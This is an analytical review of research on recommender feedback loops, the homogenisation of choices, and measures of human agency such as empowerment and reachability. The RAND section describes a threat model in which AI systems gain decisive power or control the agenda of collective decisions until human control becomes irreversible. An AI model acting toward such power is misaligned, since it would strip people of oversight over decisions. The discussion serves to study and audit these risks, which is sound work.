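Even a small push eventually makes a lead permanent, whereas any lead will disappear without one if the simulation runs for long enough. So the direction of change in the simulation is correct. But after 10,000 steps the average lead is less than 50% larger than under random drift, which left all four actions in use. A push this small should make the person's choices more uneven by then, but it is hard to see how it would reduce four actions to one.

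Something else in the simulation probably speeds up the process. The paper's account of the simulations describes the random influence as uniform, but it doesn't give the range. Nor does it give the update equation or the rule by which the person chooses an action. There are several possibilities:

- The random steps might fall between 0 and A instead of between −A and A. They would then vary half as much, and the push would match them after about 3,300 steps. In the case of two actions, it would double the average lead after 10,000 steps, and a lead of that size would have only a 2% chance of ever disappearing.
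- The random influence might be a fresh fluctuation around a steady value at each step, instead of adding up over time. It would then never exceed A, while the push would reach A after 200 steps and 50A by the end. This would easily explain why the adviser made such a difference, but it fits badly with the description of values that drift.
- The person might always choose the action with the highest value, so that even a small lead would exclude the others. But random drift would then also produce long periods with a single favourite.

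In Mitelut's summary, most of the reward still came from one action after averaging over 100 runs. If chance determined which action produced most of the reward in each run, the average would be spread over all four actions, unless they had been ranked by their share before averaging. So the simulation may systematically favour a particular action, for a reason unrelated to the size of the push.

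None of this refutes the general argument, and a step in the simulation doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of real time. But the simulation is poor evidence that an influence 200 times weaker than ordinary chance would quickly remove people's options.

### What the simulated person loses

The simulation also assumes that suggesting an action makes people value it more. As in the models of drifting interest, the result depends on the sign of this effect. If each suggestion slightly lowered an action's value, perhaps because people dislike being told what to do, the adviser would keep bringing the leading action's value back towards the others'. The average lead would then stop growing, and the actions would continue to take turns.

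It is also unclear what the rising value represents. A caption in Mitelut's summary describes the adviser as influencing the value of an action "in the world". If so, the adviser may be making the action itself better, as a council does when it keeps repairing the most popular road, and people who choose that action more often are responding sensibly. If the adviser instead changes how much the person likes the action, the simulation is about preference drift.

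The other three actions remain available, but the person stops choosing them, and the simulation uses the number of actions still in use as a stand-in for agency. Option loss can mean that a person can no longer choose an alternative, or only that in practice they never will. Someone who eats at the same café every day because they love it has lost options only in the second sense. They can go elsewhere if the cook leaves, whereas someone whose town has lost all its other cafés can't.

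The person is better off with the adviser as measured by reward, the only standard built into the simulation. The simulated person has no wish to keep several options open, so losing them doesn't in itself reduce the reward. For the same reason, the simulation can't settle the objection that a well-aligned system would protect people's options because people value them.

A test for a more serious loss could make the favoured action worthless and measure how quickly the person went back to the others. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate of 100 would fall below 1 in 44 steps. A learner who still saw the results of the other actions would then switch easily. Real people may find it much harder, because they can lose skills and contacts they have stopped using.

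### A proposed experiment with chess players

*In the Mirror* (2023) proposes measuring the effect of a feedback loop on real people by having chess players compete repeatedly against an AI model of themselves, called a mirror. The paper came out of a two-week research event that Mitelut organised with Esben Kran. The proposal builds on earlier work in which researchers trained models on individual players' games from the website Lichess. Those models reproduced both a player's good moves and their mistakes, and could identify a player from a series of moves with 98% accuracy.

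The hypothesis is that playing against an opponent with the same weaknesses will reinforce a player's bad habits and make their play less varied. Both the player and the mirror would first play against other people, to establish how good they are. The player would then face the mirror over a set period, during which the researchers would retrain it on the new games. Afterwards, they would look for changes in:

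- the player's rating;
- the frequency of blunders, meaning moves that reduce the estimated chance of winning by more than 10%;
- the average loss in the quality of the player's position compared with perfect play;
- the variety of openings and moves;
- how confidently the mirror predicts the player's next move.

One proposed measure of variety is entropy, which is highest when someone uses all their options equally. A player who uses four openings equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. If they start playing one opening 85% of the time and each of the others 5%, entropy falls to about 0.85 bits, even though they still play all four.

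*In the Mirror* presents a design and reports no results. Its contributors didn't have time to build the system for retraining the mirrors. They also tried and failed to support games from Chess.com, which would have given them a larger pool of players.

The hypothesis could easily be wrong. A player who knows their own habits might learn to exploit the mirror's mistakes, and so recognise and correct the same mistakes in their own play. Less variety could also reflect improvement, if a player drops two openings they handle badly. Measuring blunders and ratings as well as variety, as planned, would help distinguish improvement from decline.

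The design needs a comparison group. It compares players before and after they play the mirror, so it can't separate the effect of the mirror from the effect of playing many extra games. Half the players could instead face an ordinary chess program of the same strength. If their openings narrowed just as much, the mirror would not be the cause.

Even a positive result would not transfer directly to recommenders. *In the Mirror* acknowledges that chess has clear mistakes and a known objective, and that players choose to face the model, whereas people seldom choose the algorithm behind their feed. The model is also an opponent and never suggests a move. An experiment closer to Mitelut and colleagues' simulation would give players an adviser that recommends moves in their own style, then remove it and see which moves they still play. Either experiment would still measure how people respond to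 such a system, which Mitelut and colleagues had to assume in their simulation.

### Collective decisions and control of the agenda

Groups can lose agency too. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model this for the research organisation RAND in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, the minimal decisive coalitions are the ten possible groups of three.

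The model includes three ways AI can reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power alongside people. In agenda control, AI systems influence which alternatives reach the people who decide.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics for tracking these changes: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The table shows simple versions of these metrics for the committee of five.

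| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Size of each | Made up only of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people, after two leave | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Five people, with an AI system choosing the shortlist | 10 | 3 | 10 |

When two AI systems take seats, nine of the ten minimal coalitions include at least one of them. The three remaining people can still win a vote on their own, but only if they all agree.

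The bottom row matches the top one because the same five people still vote by majority. Suppose there are 20 proposals and the AI system forwards three to the committee. The committee has full control over those three and none over the other 17. An auditor who only counted coalitions in the final vote would miss this. The auditor would need to ask who can decide among all 20 proposals, which is harder because it requires a record of the proposals the system left out.

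In the model's terminal state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The number of coalitions alone does not show that people have lost control, because that also depends on the coalition's members. For example, a jury of five people who must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition, and it consists entirely of people.

Moon and Boudreaux treat the terminal state as irreversible. In an interview for RAND, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives practical reasons for this: AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. These reasons are plausible, but they concern skills and institutions, which the number of coalitions doesn't measure. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations check separately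 whether they could restore human decision-making. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure.

Of the three pathways, agenda control is the most like recommendation. A streaming service chooses which films Maya sees on the homepage, though she still picks the one she watches. Boudreaux points out that people wouldn't know about the options that an AI system excludes. They may therefore lose an option without any change in what they want. In Mitelut and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the person could still choose the neglected actions but no longer valued them enough to do so.

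The comparison has limits. Maya can search for a film that isn't on her homepage, ask a friend or use another service, whereas a committee may have to vote on the shortlist it receives. But Maya usually sees her homepage alone, while committee members can question a shortlist together and may notice that a proposal they expected is missing.

RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. Boudreaux suggests looking at how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system handles. Override rates could be hard to interpret, because people might accept nearly every recommendation either because the recommendations are good or because they have stopped checking them. They also don't measure which alternatives the system left out. Boudreaux writes down some ideas before asking an AI model for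 any, for fear of accepting whatever it offers. Comparing such a list with the model's options can also help a person notice what is missing.

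## Simulated populations and the homogenisation of choices

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed preferences and found that most of the recommenders they tested made the users' choices more alike than they needed to be.

### Homogenisation with fixed preferences

Each item has a fixed value to each user, between 0 and 1. Users know about 98% of that value in advance, on average, and the recommender knows none of it. In every round, the system ranks the items and each user picks the one with the highest score:

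score = known value × rank^(−0.8)

The second factor represents people's tendency to click near the top of a list. It is 1 for the first item, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth. If Maya values the tenth item at 0.9, it scores only 0.14, so she picks the top item over it even if she values the top item at 0.2. Users pick one item per round and never pick the same item twice. Ten new items arrive each round, and the system mixes them with its recommendations.

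Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders. Four used standard methods: ranking items by popularity, matching items' attributes to the user's tastes (content filtering), following the choices of the user's friends (social filtering), and matrix factorisation. The fifth ranked items at random, and the sixth, the "ideal" recommender, ranked them by their true value to the user. In one version of the simulation, the system trained once, after 50 rounds, then ran for 50 more. In the other, it trained after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

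People with similar tastes should make similar choices, so some overlap is a sign that a recommender is working. To allow for this, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user the recommender treated as most similar, and calculated the Jaccard index of the items the two had chosen. They then subtracted the same pair's index under ideal recommendations. A positive result means the pair's choices overlapped more than they would have with ideal recommendations.

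After one round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, it rose above the ideal level under every recommender except the random one, and kept rising without a matching gain in value to users. The same four recommenders also made randomly paired users too similar. Ranking by popularity increased their similarity the most, and content filtering the least.

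Users who got less value from their choices, relative to the ideal, also tended to make choices that overlapped more with those of their nearest neighbour. One plausible reason is that the system describes tastes with only a few numbers, which fit unusual users badly. The correlation doesn't show that becoming more like others reduced the value these users got, because poor recommendations could cause both.

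Users' tastes never change in this model, so if the ranking disappeared, they would immediately go back to choosing by those tastes. The result therefore doesn't depend on the disputed assumptions about how exposure changes people. It does depend on position strongly affecting choice, although Chaney and colleagues report that other formulas for that effect gave similar results. Because the comparison is with ideal recommendations, the result doesn't show how similar people's choices would be without a recommender.

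### The diversity paradox

The diversity paradox, in which each person's choices become more varied while the population's choices become less varied, predates most of these simulations. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) wanted to reconcile two common views of recommendations in online shops. Customers said that recommendations helped them discover new products, while some researchers suspected that they only made popular products more popular.

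Their mathematical model has two products, white and black. Suppose that shoppers would buy white 60% of the time if left alone. The recommender always suggests whichever product has sold more so far. A shopper accepts the suggestion with probability r and otherwise buys what they would have bought anyway:

chance of buying white, if white leads = 0.6 × (1 − r) + r

chance of buying white, if black leads = 0.6 × (1 − r)

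If r is 0.5, white gets 80% of sales while it leads. But if black gets ahead through a few chance early purchases, white gets only 30%, so black will probably stay ahead. The market can therefore settle on the product that fewer people would have chosen, and in both cases sales are more concentrated than the original 60–40 split. If r is 0.1, white still gets 54% of sales when black is ahead, so it eventually catches up, as it does for any r below one-sixth.

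The same model can also spread sales more evenly. If shoppers would buy white 80% of the time and r is 0.5, an early lead for black produces a 60–40 split in black's favour, which is less concentrated than 80–20.

Because a model with only two products leaves little room for discovery, Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated shoppers choosing among many products with working recommender algorithms. They found that individual diversity could increase while the diversity of total sales decreased, because the recommender introduced people to products that were new to them, but often the same products for everyone. Common algorithms learn from sales or ratings, so they cannot recommend a product that has little history, even if people would like it. The effect on total diversity also depends partly on what people would otherwise use to choose. If a recommender replaces a best-seller list, total diversity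 may rise, because a best-seller list favours popular products even more.

### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

Barlacchi and colleagues revisited the paradox by running their 24-month simulation with eight recommenders and five adoption rates: 0 (people ignore the recommender), 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 (people choose only from its list). On each simulated day, each person picked as many items as they had on that day in the real data. The table shows how the final results changed as the adoption rate rose.

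| | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,021 | 366 |
| Catalogue | 1,448 items | 9,254 artists |
| Unevenness of each person's choices (individual Gini) | Changed little | Fell sharply with all eight recommenders |
| Concentration of all choices (collective Gini) | Usually rose, from 0.71 to 0.95 with SpectralCF | Changed little |
| Overlap between users (Jaccard index) | More than doubled with three recommenders | Rose by 15% at most |

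SpectralCF, which looks for patterns in the whole network of users and items, had the strongest effect on Amazon. For example, coffee sales were 36% higher at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while sales of electrical outlets were 86% lower.

The three recommenders that made Amazon users most alike were SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR. In a test before the simulation began, their suggestions covered only 1.7% (about 25 items), 4.1% and 7.5% of the Amazon catalogue, respectively. The suggestions of the other five covered at least 39%. The concentration at full adoption therefore probably comes more from how few items these three systems suggested from the start than from retraining. A designer could detect this low coverage without simulating a feedback loop.

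On Last.fm, the most popular music gained plays mainly because its existing listeners played it more, and it gained almost no new listeners. With SpectralCF, the individual Gini coefficient fell because people spread their listening more evenly over music they already knew. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore warn against taking the fall as a sign that people explored more. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, did bring new listeners to niche artists, and it was the only system that slightly reduced the overlap between listeners. The paradox therefore appeared on Amazon with some systems and barely at all on Last.fm.

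### Why individual diversity fell at every adoption rate

Barlacchi and colleagues also tracked the same measures month by month. At every adoption rate and on both platforms, the average individual Gini coefficient rose throughout the two years, as people's choices became more uneven. At higher adoption rates, the coefficient started lower but rose in much the same way. They conclude that the feedback loop steadily narrows what individuals consume, and that the extra diversity at high adoption rates is illusory.

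The curve for an adoption rate of zero is a problem for this conclusion. At that rate nobody picks from the recommender's list, so the recommender can't be making their choices more uneven. If it sped up the process for people who did use it, the curves for higher adoption rates should be steeper, but they aren't noticeably steeper.

The rule for independent choices could also contribute to the rise, because it draws two-fifths of each person's options from their own past favourites, so whatever they have chosen most tends to come up again. But it can't be the only cause, because the curve still rises at an adoption rate of 1, when nobody uses the rule.

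At every adoption rate, Barlacchi and colleagues calculate the coefficient from everything a person has chosen so far, leaving out items the person has never chosen. These totals can become more uneven even if the person's behaviour stays the same. For example, if Maya plays her favourite artist ten times every month and tries one new artist once, her favourite's total grows by ten each month while each new artist's total stays at one.

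| Months | Plays of favourite | Artists played once | Gini, all months so far | Gini, latest month only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 60 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 24 | 240 | 24 | 0.87 | 0.41 |

Her habits have not changed since the first month, and she has now heard 25 artists instead of two. Yet the cumulative coefficient has more than doubled, which looks like a severe loss of diversity.

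Accumulating counts are therefore the simplest explanation for the shared upward trend, though the recommender and the rule for independent choices may each contribute at the adoption rates where they operate. Calculating the coefficient separately for each month would help test this. The best way to judge the recommender's effect for now is to compare different adoption rates in the same month. On Last.fm, that comparison shows that people spread their choices more evenly when they follow recommendations.

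Overlap between users has a similar problem, because it is also calculated from everything they have chosen so far. If two people each pick at random from the same catalogue, their expected Jaccard index is about 0.05 when each has tried a tenth of it, and about 0.33 when each has tried half. This may partly explain why overlap grew on Amazon at every adoption rate, but not on Last.fm, where the catalogue is six times as large. It can't easily explain why overlap at the end was more than twice as high with full adoption as with none, since people made the same number of choices in both cases.

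### What people would do without a recommender

To show what a recommender changes, a simulation must also include people who choose without one, and researchers make very different assumptions about how these people behave. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) assumes that they don't know in advance what they will like, and that they learn from experience.

The model places 200 items in a ring, with similar items next to each other, such as *John Wick* and its sequel. Suppose Maya expects every film to be worth 0 to her, and *John Wick* turns out to be worth 0.5. If the correlation between neighbouring films is 0.5, she now expects 0.25 from the sequel and 0.125 from a film two places away, so she watches the sequel. If *John Wick* had been worth −0.5, she would expect −0.25 from the sequel and −0.125 from the more distant film. She would then choose the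 more distant film, unless she disliked uncertainty enough to prefer the more predictable sequel.

Users who chose 20 items in this way, without recommendations, picked items that were closer and closer together because they knew most about the part of the catalogue they had already tried. This would explain an earlier finding that MovieLens users who didn't follow recommendations also came to watch a narrower range of films.

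Aridor and colleagues then added a recommender that combines information about how much people in general value each item with the user's own expectations. Users now ranged more widely, because they learned about good items far from the ones they had tried. But their choices also overlapped more, because everybody received the same information about general appeal. Overlap was lowest without recommendations and highest with them. Users who knew exactly what they would like, and so could choose what was best for them, fell in between.

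This recommender is given the general value of every item at the start and never retrains, so the trade-off arises without a feedback loop. More variety also doesn't always make people better off. Among users who were indifferent to risk and had no recommendations, those with the most varied choices tended to get less value, because they had switched to different items after disappointments.

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, dispute that a recommender makes people more alike by broadening each person's range. They measure the two things separately. Diversity between users is the variance of their average genres, with each genre represented by a number. Diversity within users is the average variance of the genres that one person consumes. Dividing the first by the second gives their measure of the filter bubble effect:

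filter bubble effect = diversity between users / diversity within users

If diversity between users falls from 4 to 1 while diversity within users stays at 2, the effect falls from 2 to 0.5. By this measure the bubbles have shrunk, although nobody's own range has widened. The simulations produced roughly this pattern when recommendations relied on past consumption. People moved towards the same blockbusters, but the variety within each person's choices hardly changed.

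The two models probably produce different results because their users behave differently without recommendations. In Aridor and colleagues' model, users learn about similar items from each one they try, so they narrow their own choices unless something draws them elsewhere. In Anwar and colleagues' model, users have a rough idea of each item's quality and genre, and trying one item tells them nothing about others, so a recommender has less of this narrowing to undo.

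### When the same statistical habit has opposite effects

Another way to build a baseline is to model choices with and without a recommender in ways that are as similar as possible. *To Recommend or Not?* (Chang and Ugander, 2021) does this with two models of choosing a film. In the "organic" model, people know their own tastes but have to guess what each film is like from trailers and reviews. In the recommender model, the system knows the films but has to guess the person's taste. In both models, the film chosen is the one that seems closest to the person's taste.

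Adjusting guesses for error by moving them towards the middle makes them more accurate on average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Suppose tastes and films both lie on a line centred on 0, and Maya's taste is at 0.75. If she knows that trailers exaggerate, she will choose a film that looks more extreme than she wants, expecting it to turn out about right. A recommender that makes the same kind of adjustment will estimate that her taste is closer to 0 than it appears, and give her a film nearer the middle.

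The table uses Chang and Ugander's formulas for a large population and an unlimited supply of films. Tastes and films each have a variance of 1, and the errors in the guesses have a variance of 0.5. A mismatch is the squared distance between a person's taste and the film they get.

| | Variance of chosen films | Average mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| People choose, without shrinkage | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| People choose, with shrinkage | 1.33 | 0.33 |
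| Recommender chooses, without shrinkage | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Recommender chooses, with shrinkage | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Without shrinkage, the recommender gives the population almost twice as much variety as people would find for themselves, though a third of it comes from mistakes about their tastes. With shrinkage, it gives them half as much as they would find for themselves. People are then equally well matched on average with and without the recommender, so a satisfaction survey might not detect any difference. Whether a recommender homogenises choices can therefore depend on how carefully people would otherwise read the reviews.

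Chang and Ugander repeated the comparison with tastes and films estimated from MovieLens ratings. With 300 simulated users and 2,514 films, more shrinkage again made people's own choices more varied and the recommender's choices less varied. Each person chooses only once in this model, so it doesn't show whether the differences would grow or fade as the system retrained.

### Recommending places to visit

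The baseline in Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026), in *The urban impact of AI*, is a creature of habit. Their simulation uses visits to restaurants, shops and other venues in New York, recorded by the app Foursquare. The real data determine what kind of place a person goes to next, and the simulation chooses the particular venue. A person who doesn't follow the recommender visits somewhere new with a probability of

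0.6 × (number of venues already visited)^(−0.21)

Someone who knows ten venues therefore tries a new one 37% of the time, and someone who knows 100 tries a new one 23% of the time. Otherwise, they return to a venue they know, most often the ones they have visited most. The recommender retrains every week.

All the recommenders made individuals' visits more even. MultiVAE, a neural network that learns compact descriptions of people's tastes, had the strongest effect. As its adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, the average individual Gini coefficient fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, while the collective coefficient rose by 47%, to 0.7. One simulated New Yorker who had mostly visited two places in Midtown Manhattan began to go all over the city, while the population as a whole crowded into fewer venues. Results for Tokyo were similar.

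To find out how both changes could happen at once, Mauro and colleagues looked at which new venues people visited. In the original data, the most popular tenth of venues accounted for 33% of all pairs of a person and a venue they had visited. When everyone followed MultiVAE, the same venues accounted for 57% of the new pairs. People broadened their own habits by going to places that were already popular. The comparison is imperfect because it sets first visits under the recommender against all earlier visits, including those to old favourites. A comparison with first visits by people who ignored the recommender would better show how much of the shift the system caused.

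The baseline also makes both halves of the paradox more likely. Simulated people who keep returning to their favourites start with little variety in their visits, so it can easily increase. When they explore, they favour areas with many venues, whether or not those venues are popular, which spreads their visits widely across the city. Real people also ask friends, read guidebooks and join queues. If the baseline included those influences, visits might already be concentrated even without an app.

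ItemKNN was an exception to the paradox even here, slightly reducing the collective coefficient to 0.44 and making individuals' visits a little more even. It had also produced the least concentration on Last.fm. Across these simulations, the choice of algorithm often matters more than whether there is a feedback loop.

### Loops between people and language models

All these simulations model what people choose, and most keep tastes fixed. Qiu and colleagues ask whether a language model could make people's beliefs alike by repeating their own views back to them. They use "lock-in" for a state in which some beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

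In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking measurements, which contain random errors, and also consults the AI system, which learns from everyone's current beliefs. A belief has a level of confidence attached to it, and more confident beliefs carry more weight when people combine them. For each person, the rule is:

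new confidence = confidence from own measurements + trust in the AI system × its confidence

The AI system applies a similar rule to everyone's beliefs added together. Nobody allows for the fact that some of the confidence they receive was originally their own. Each time it travels from the people to the AI system and back, this recycled confidence grows or shrinks by a factor of

number of people × AI system's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI system

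With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.1, the factor is 1. If people's trust falls to 0.05, the factor is 0.5, so each echo is half as strong as the last and new measurements eventually correct any errors. If their trust is 0.2, the factor is 2. Recycled confidence then doubles with every round trip, while new measurements add to confidence only at a steady rate. New measurements soon make little difference, and the group converges on a value that depends mostly on its earliest measurements.

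Qiu and colleagues prove that, above a factor of 1, the group has no chance of converging on the true value. The theorem counts any departure from the exact truth as false, however small, so the result may be less serious than it sounds. If a group locked in the average of its first 100 measurements, the typical error would be a tenth of that in a single measurement. It is more worrying that the group would be far too confident and unable to respond if the facts changed.

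The threshold is also harder to reach than the number of AI users might suggest. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. If the AI system averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, its trust in each of 100 people would be 0.01. The factor would then equal each person's trust in the AI system, and lock-in would require people to trust the system more than they trust themselves.

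### Simulated debates and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then simulated conversations instead of using equations. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with differing views on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that read everyone's views and wrote a summary. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert and revised their opinions after each consultation. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

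On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average view started near 0.5 and ended near 0.9 after 200 rounds. In the mathematical model, by contrast, an evenly divided group should settle near the middle, because the shared belief is a weighted average of what people have measured. No new evidence arrived during the debates that could have changed participants' minds. The language model's own leanings may have pushed the group to one side, especially since the same model played every participant.

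Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year through a website other than ChatGPT's own. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity ranges from 0, if all the concepts in a set are identical, to 1, if they are all unrelated. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

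Over the year, the diversity of concepts about values fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. When concepts unrelated to values are also counted, diversity fell with both models. The difference may have arisen because people moved certain kinds of task from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this would account for such a large gap in concepts about values.

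They also tested whether the trend changed when the website switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches for which they had data. On some other measures, the result for the last GPT-3.5 switch was unclear. In a separate analysis, they followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for factors such as language and the passage of time. All six measures of diversity fell after version changes, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

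These results suggest that changing the model can change what people write about. They are much weaker evidence of a loop, in which the new version makes people more alike because it has learned from their earlier conversations. A new version may also differ in style, abilities or the requests it refuses, and any of these could affect what people ask. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and recommend randomised experiments. An AI company could test for the loop by training two versions that differ only in whether they have learned from recent users, and randomly assigning people to them.

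## Whether varied inputs keep choices open

Showing people more varied things is an obvious remedy for narrowing, but whether it keeps their choices open depends on what they want to keep open. Maya might want a long list to choose from, a choice that makes a noticeable difference, or the power to change what goes on the list. More variety can improve one of these without improving the others.

### Counting the options

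Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to compare sets of options by the freedom they offer. As van Hees explained in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004), they started from three rules:

- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- Two options together offer more freedom than either one alone.
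- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three rules is a count of the options, which they considered naive. Suppose one traveller can only take a train and another can only take a blue car. The two are equally free under the first rule. If both can now also take a red car, they are still equally free under the third rule, even though one can choose between a train and a car and the other can only choose the colour of a car.

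Recommendation lists can have the same problem. Suppose a music app offers Maya one of the menus in the table, and all the remasters sound the same to her.

| Menu | Options | Kinds of option | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jazz album, one folk album | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Four remasters of the jazz album, one folk album | 5 | 2 | 1 bit |
| One jazz album, one folk album, one rap album | 3 | 3 | 1.58 bits |

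The menu with the remasters gives her hardly any more choice than the first menu, although a simple count of options ranks it as offering the most freedom. The "kinds" column follows a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu, which sorts similar options into groups and counts the groups. The method ignores how different the groups are. Van Hees points out that, by this measure, a blue train and a red bus offer as much freedom as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

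It is difficult to take account of how different the options are. One natural rule is that a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest option already on the menu. Suppose one menu has only a one-week holiday and another has only a four-week holiday, and both offer equal freedom. If a three-week holiday is added to both, the menu that began with one week now offers more freedom, because three is further from one than from four. Adding a two-week holiday then changes nothing, because it is one week from its nearest neighbour on both menus. So one, two and three weeks offer more freedom than two, three and four. But if the two-week holiday is added before the three-week one, the same rule gives the opposite ranking. Van Hees found similar contradictions with other ways of measuring distance, though some other theories of diversity avoid them. A platform that claims to have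 made its feed more diverse has therefore chosen one of several competing measures.

Sen objected that counting also ignores what people want, since three albums Maya hates count as much as three she loves. Van Hees replies that preferences affect how valuable freedom is, but not how much of it there is. Ignoring preferences also has a practical advantage when studying recommenders. If a recommender has led Maya to stop wanting documentaries, a measure based on her present wants would show no loss when they disappear from her options.

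### Counting the differences a person can make

The last column of the table uses a measure from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, who wanted a general way to describe how much control an animal or robot has over its surroundings. They treat its actions as signals and its later sensations as the messages received:

empowerment = the most information that actions now can carry to what the agent senses n steps later

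If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. Actions with the same effect count as one action, so the extra remasters add nothing. If Maya bought headphones that let her hear the differences between them, her empowerment with the second menu would rise to 2.32 bits, whether or not she cared about those differences. Similarly, an animal that can produce a flash it can see gains empowerment, whether or not the flash is useful.

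Empowerment also distinguishes variety from control. Suppose Maya can ask the app for jazz or folk. If it always plays what she asks for, she has 1 bit of control. If it plays the other genre a tenth of the time, she has 0.53 bits. If it chooses by coin toss, the music is just as varied, but she has no control because nothing she does affects what plays.

Klyubin and colleagues tested the idea with simulated agents on a grid. Applying it to a feed would require knowing how the feed responds to every sequence of choices.

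### Items that no rating can bring up

Reachability applies to one item at a time and is easier to calculate. In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) define an item as reachable if some allowed change to a person's ratings would cause the system to recommend it. The person might change old ratings or rate a new batch of recommendations. A person's recourse is the percentage of unseen items they can reach, and an item is available if at least one user can reach it.

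They studied matrix factorisation, which scores an item by multiplying each of its numbers by the person's corresponding number and adding the results. Suppose a system describes each film with two numbers and recommends only the film with the highest score.

| Film | Action | Comedy | Score for a viewer with 1 for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action film | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Comedy | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Action comedy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
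| Nature documentary | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the viewer's tastes, the action comedy's score is 0.4 times the action film's, plus 0.4 times the comedy's, plus 0.2 times the documentary's. A weighted average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so the action comedy never ranks first. If the films were pins on a board with a rubber band stretched around them, the available films would be the ones at the corners of the band. Even if the scores are accurate, no rating will get the action comedy recommended until the viewer has seen a film that outranks it and the system stops offering that film.

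Real systems recommend several items at once, which makes an exact check very slow. Dean and colleagues instead check whether a film makes the list of an imagined user whose numbers are identical to the film's. They lengthen the list to allow for films the user has already seen. A film that passes is certainly available, but one that fails might still be available to a user with different tastes.

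Dean and colleagues applied this test to 10,681 films, using models trained on about 10 million MovieLens ratings. When the model described each film with 16 numbers, about 60% of films passed for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% passed. They treat the 60% as the share of films available, but their test shows only that the share is at least that high. The films that failed tended to have fewer and lower ratings. If the system never recommends a film, few people will rate it, so retraining may keep it out of reach.

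A larger model doesn't necessarily give each person more control. If every film is available, a person who can set as many sufficiently different ratings as the model has numbers per film is guaranteed to be able to reach all of them. That number is 16 in the smallest model and 512 in the largest. In calculations for 100 users and the 1,000 most-rated films, larger models gave more control to people with long histories but less to people with short ones.

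Dean and colleagues also calculated how much recourse people would have if they could only react to five new films. Recourse was slightly but consistently higher when the films were random than when they were the system's top picks. This directly supports the idea that varied inputs help people steer their recommendations, at least in theory. A person shown five similar thrillers can tell the system little except how much they like thrillers.

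### Reachability when chance plays a part

Many recommenders don't always show the item with the highest score. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extended the measure to systems that choose partly at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores:

chance of an item = e^(β × its score) / the sum of e^(β × score) over all items

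A higher β makes the system follow its scores more closely. For the viewer in the table, the action comedy has a 24% chance of being recommended when β is 1 and a 0.9% chance when β is 10. An item's maximum reachability is the highest chance a person can give it by changing the ratings they control.

Randomness gives people access to more items without giving them more control. Suppose a system shows the top item 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from 100 others. A user can raise an item's chance to 90% if she can bring it to the top, but any other item stays at 0.1% whatever she does. Curmei and colleagues therefore also measure lift, which is the highest chance of seeing an item that a person can achieve, divided by the chance if they do nothing special.

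For matrix factorisation and similar methods, finding the best ratings is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it without getting stuck on a solution that is only locally best. This makes it practical to audit many pairs of people and items without predicting how people will behave. Curmei and colleagues audited recommendation models for films from MovieLens, artists from Last.fm and 247 categories of Microsoft news.

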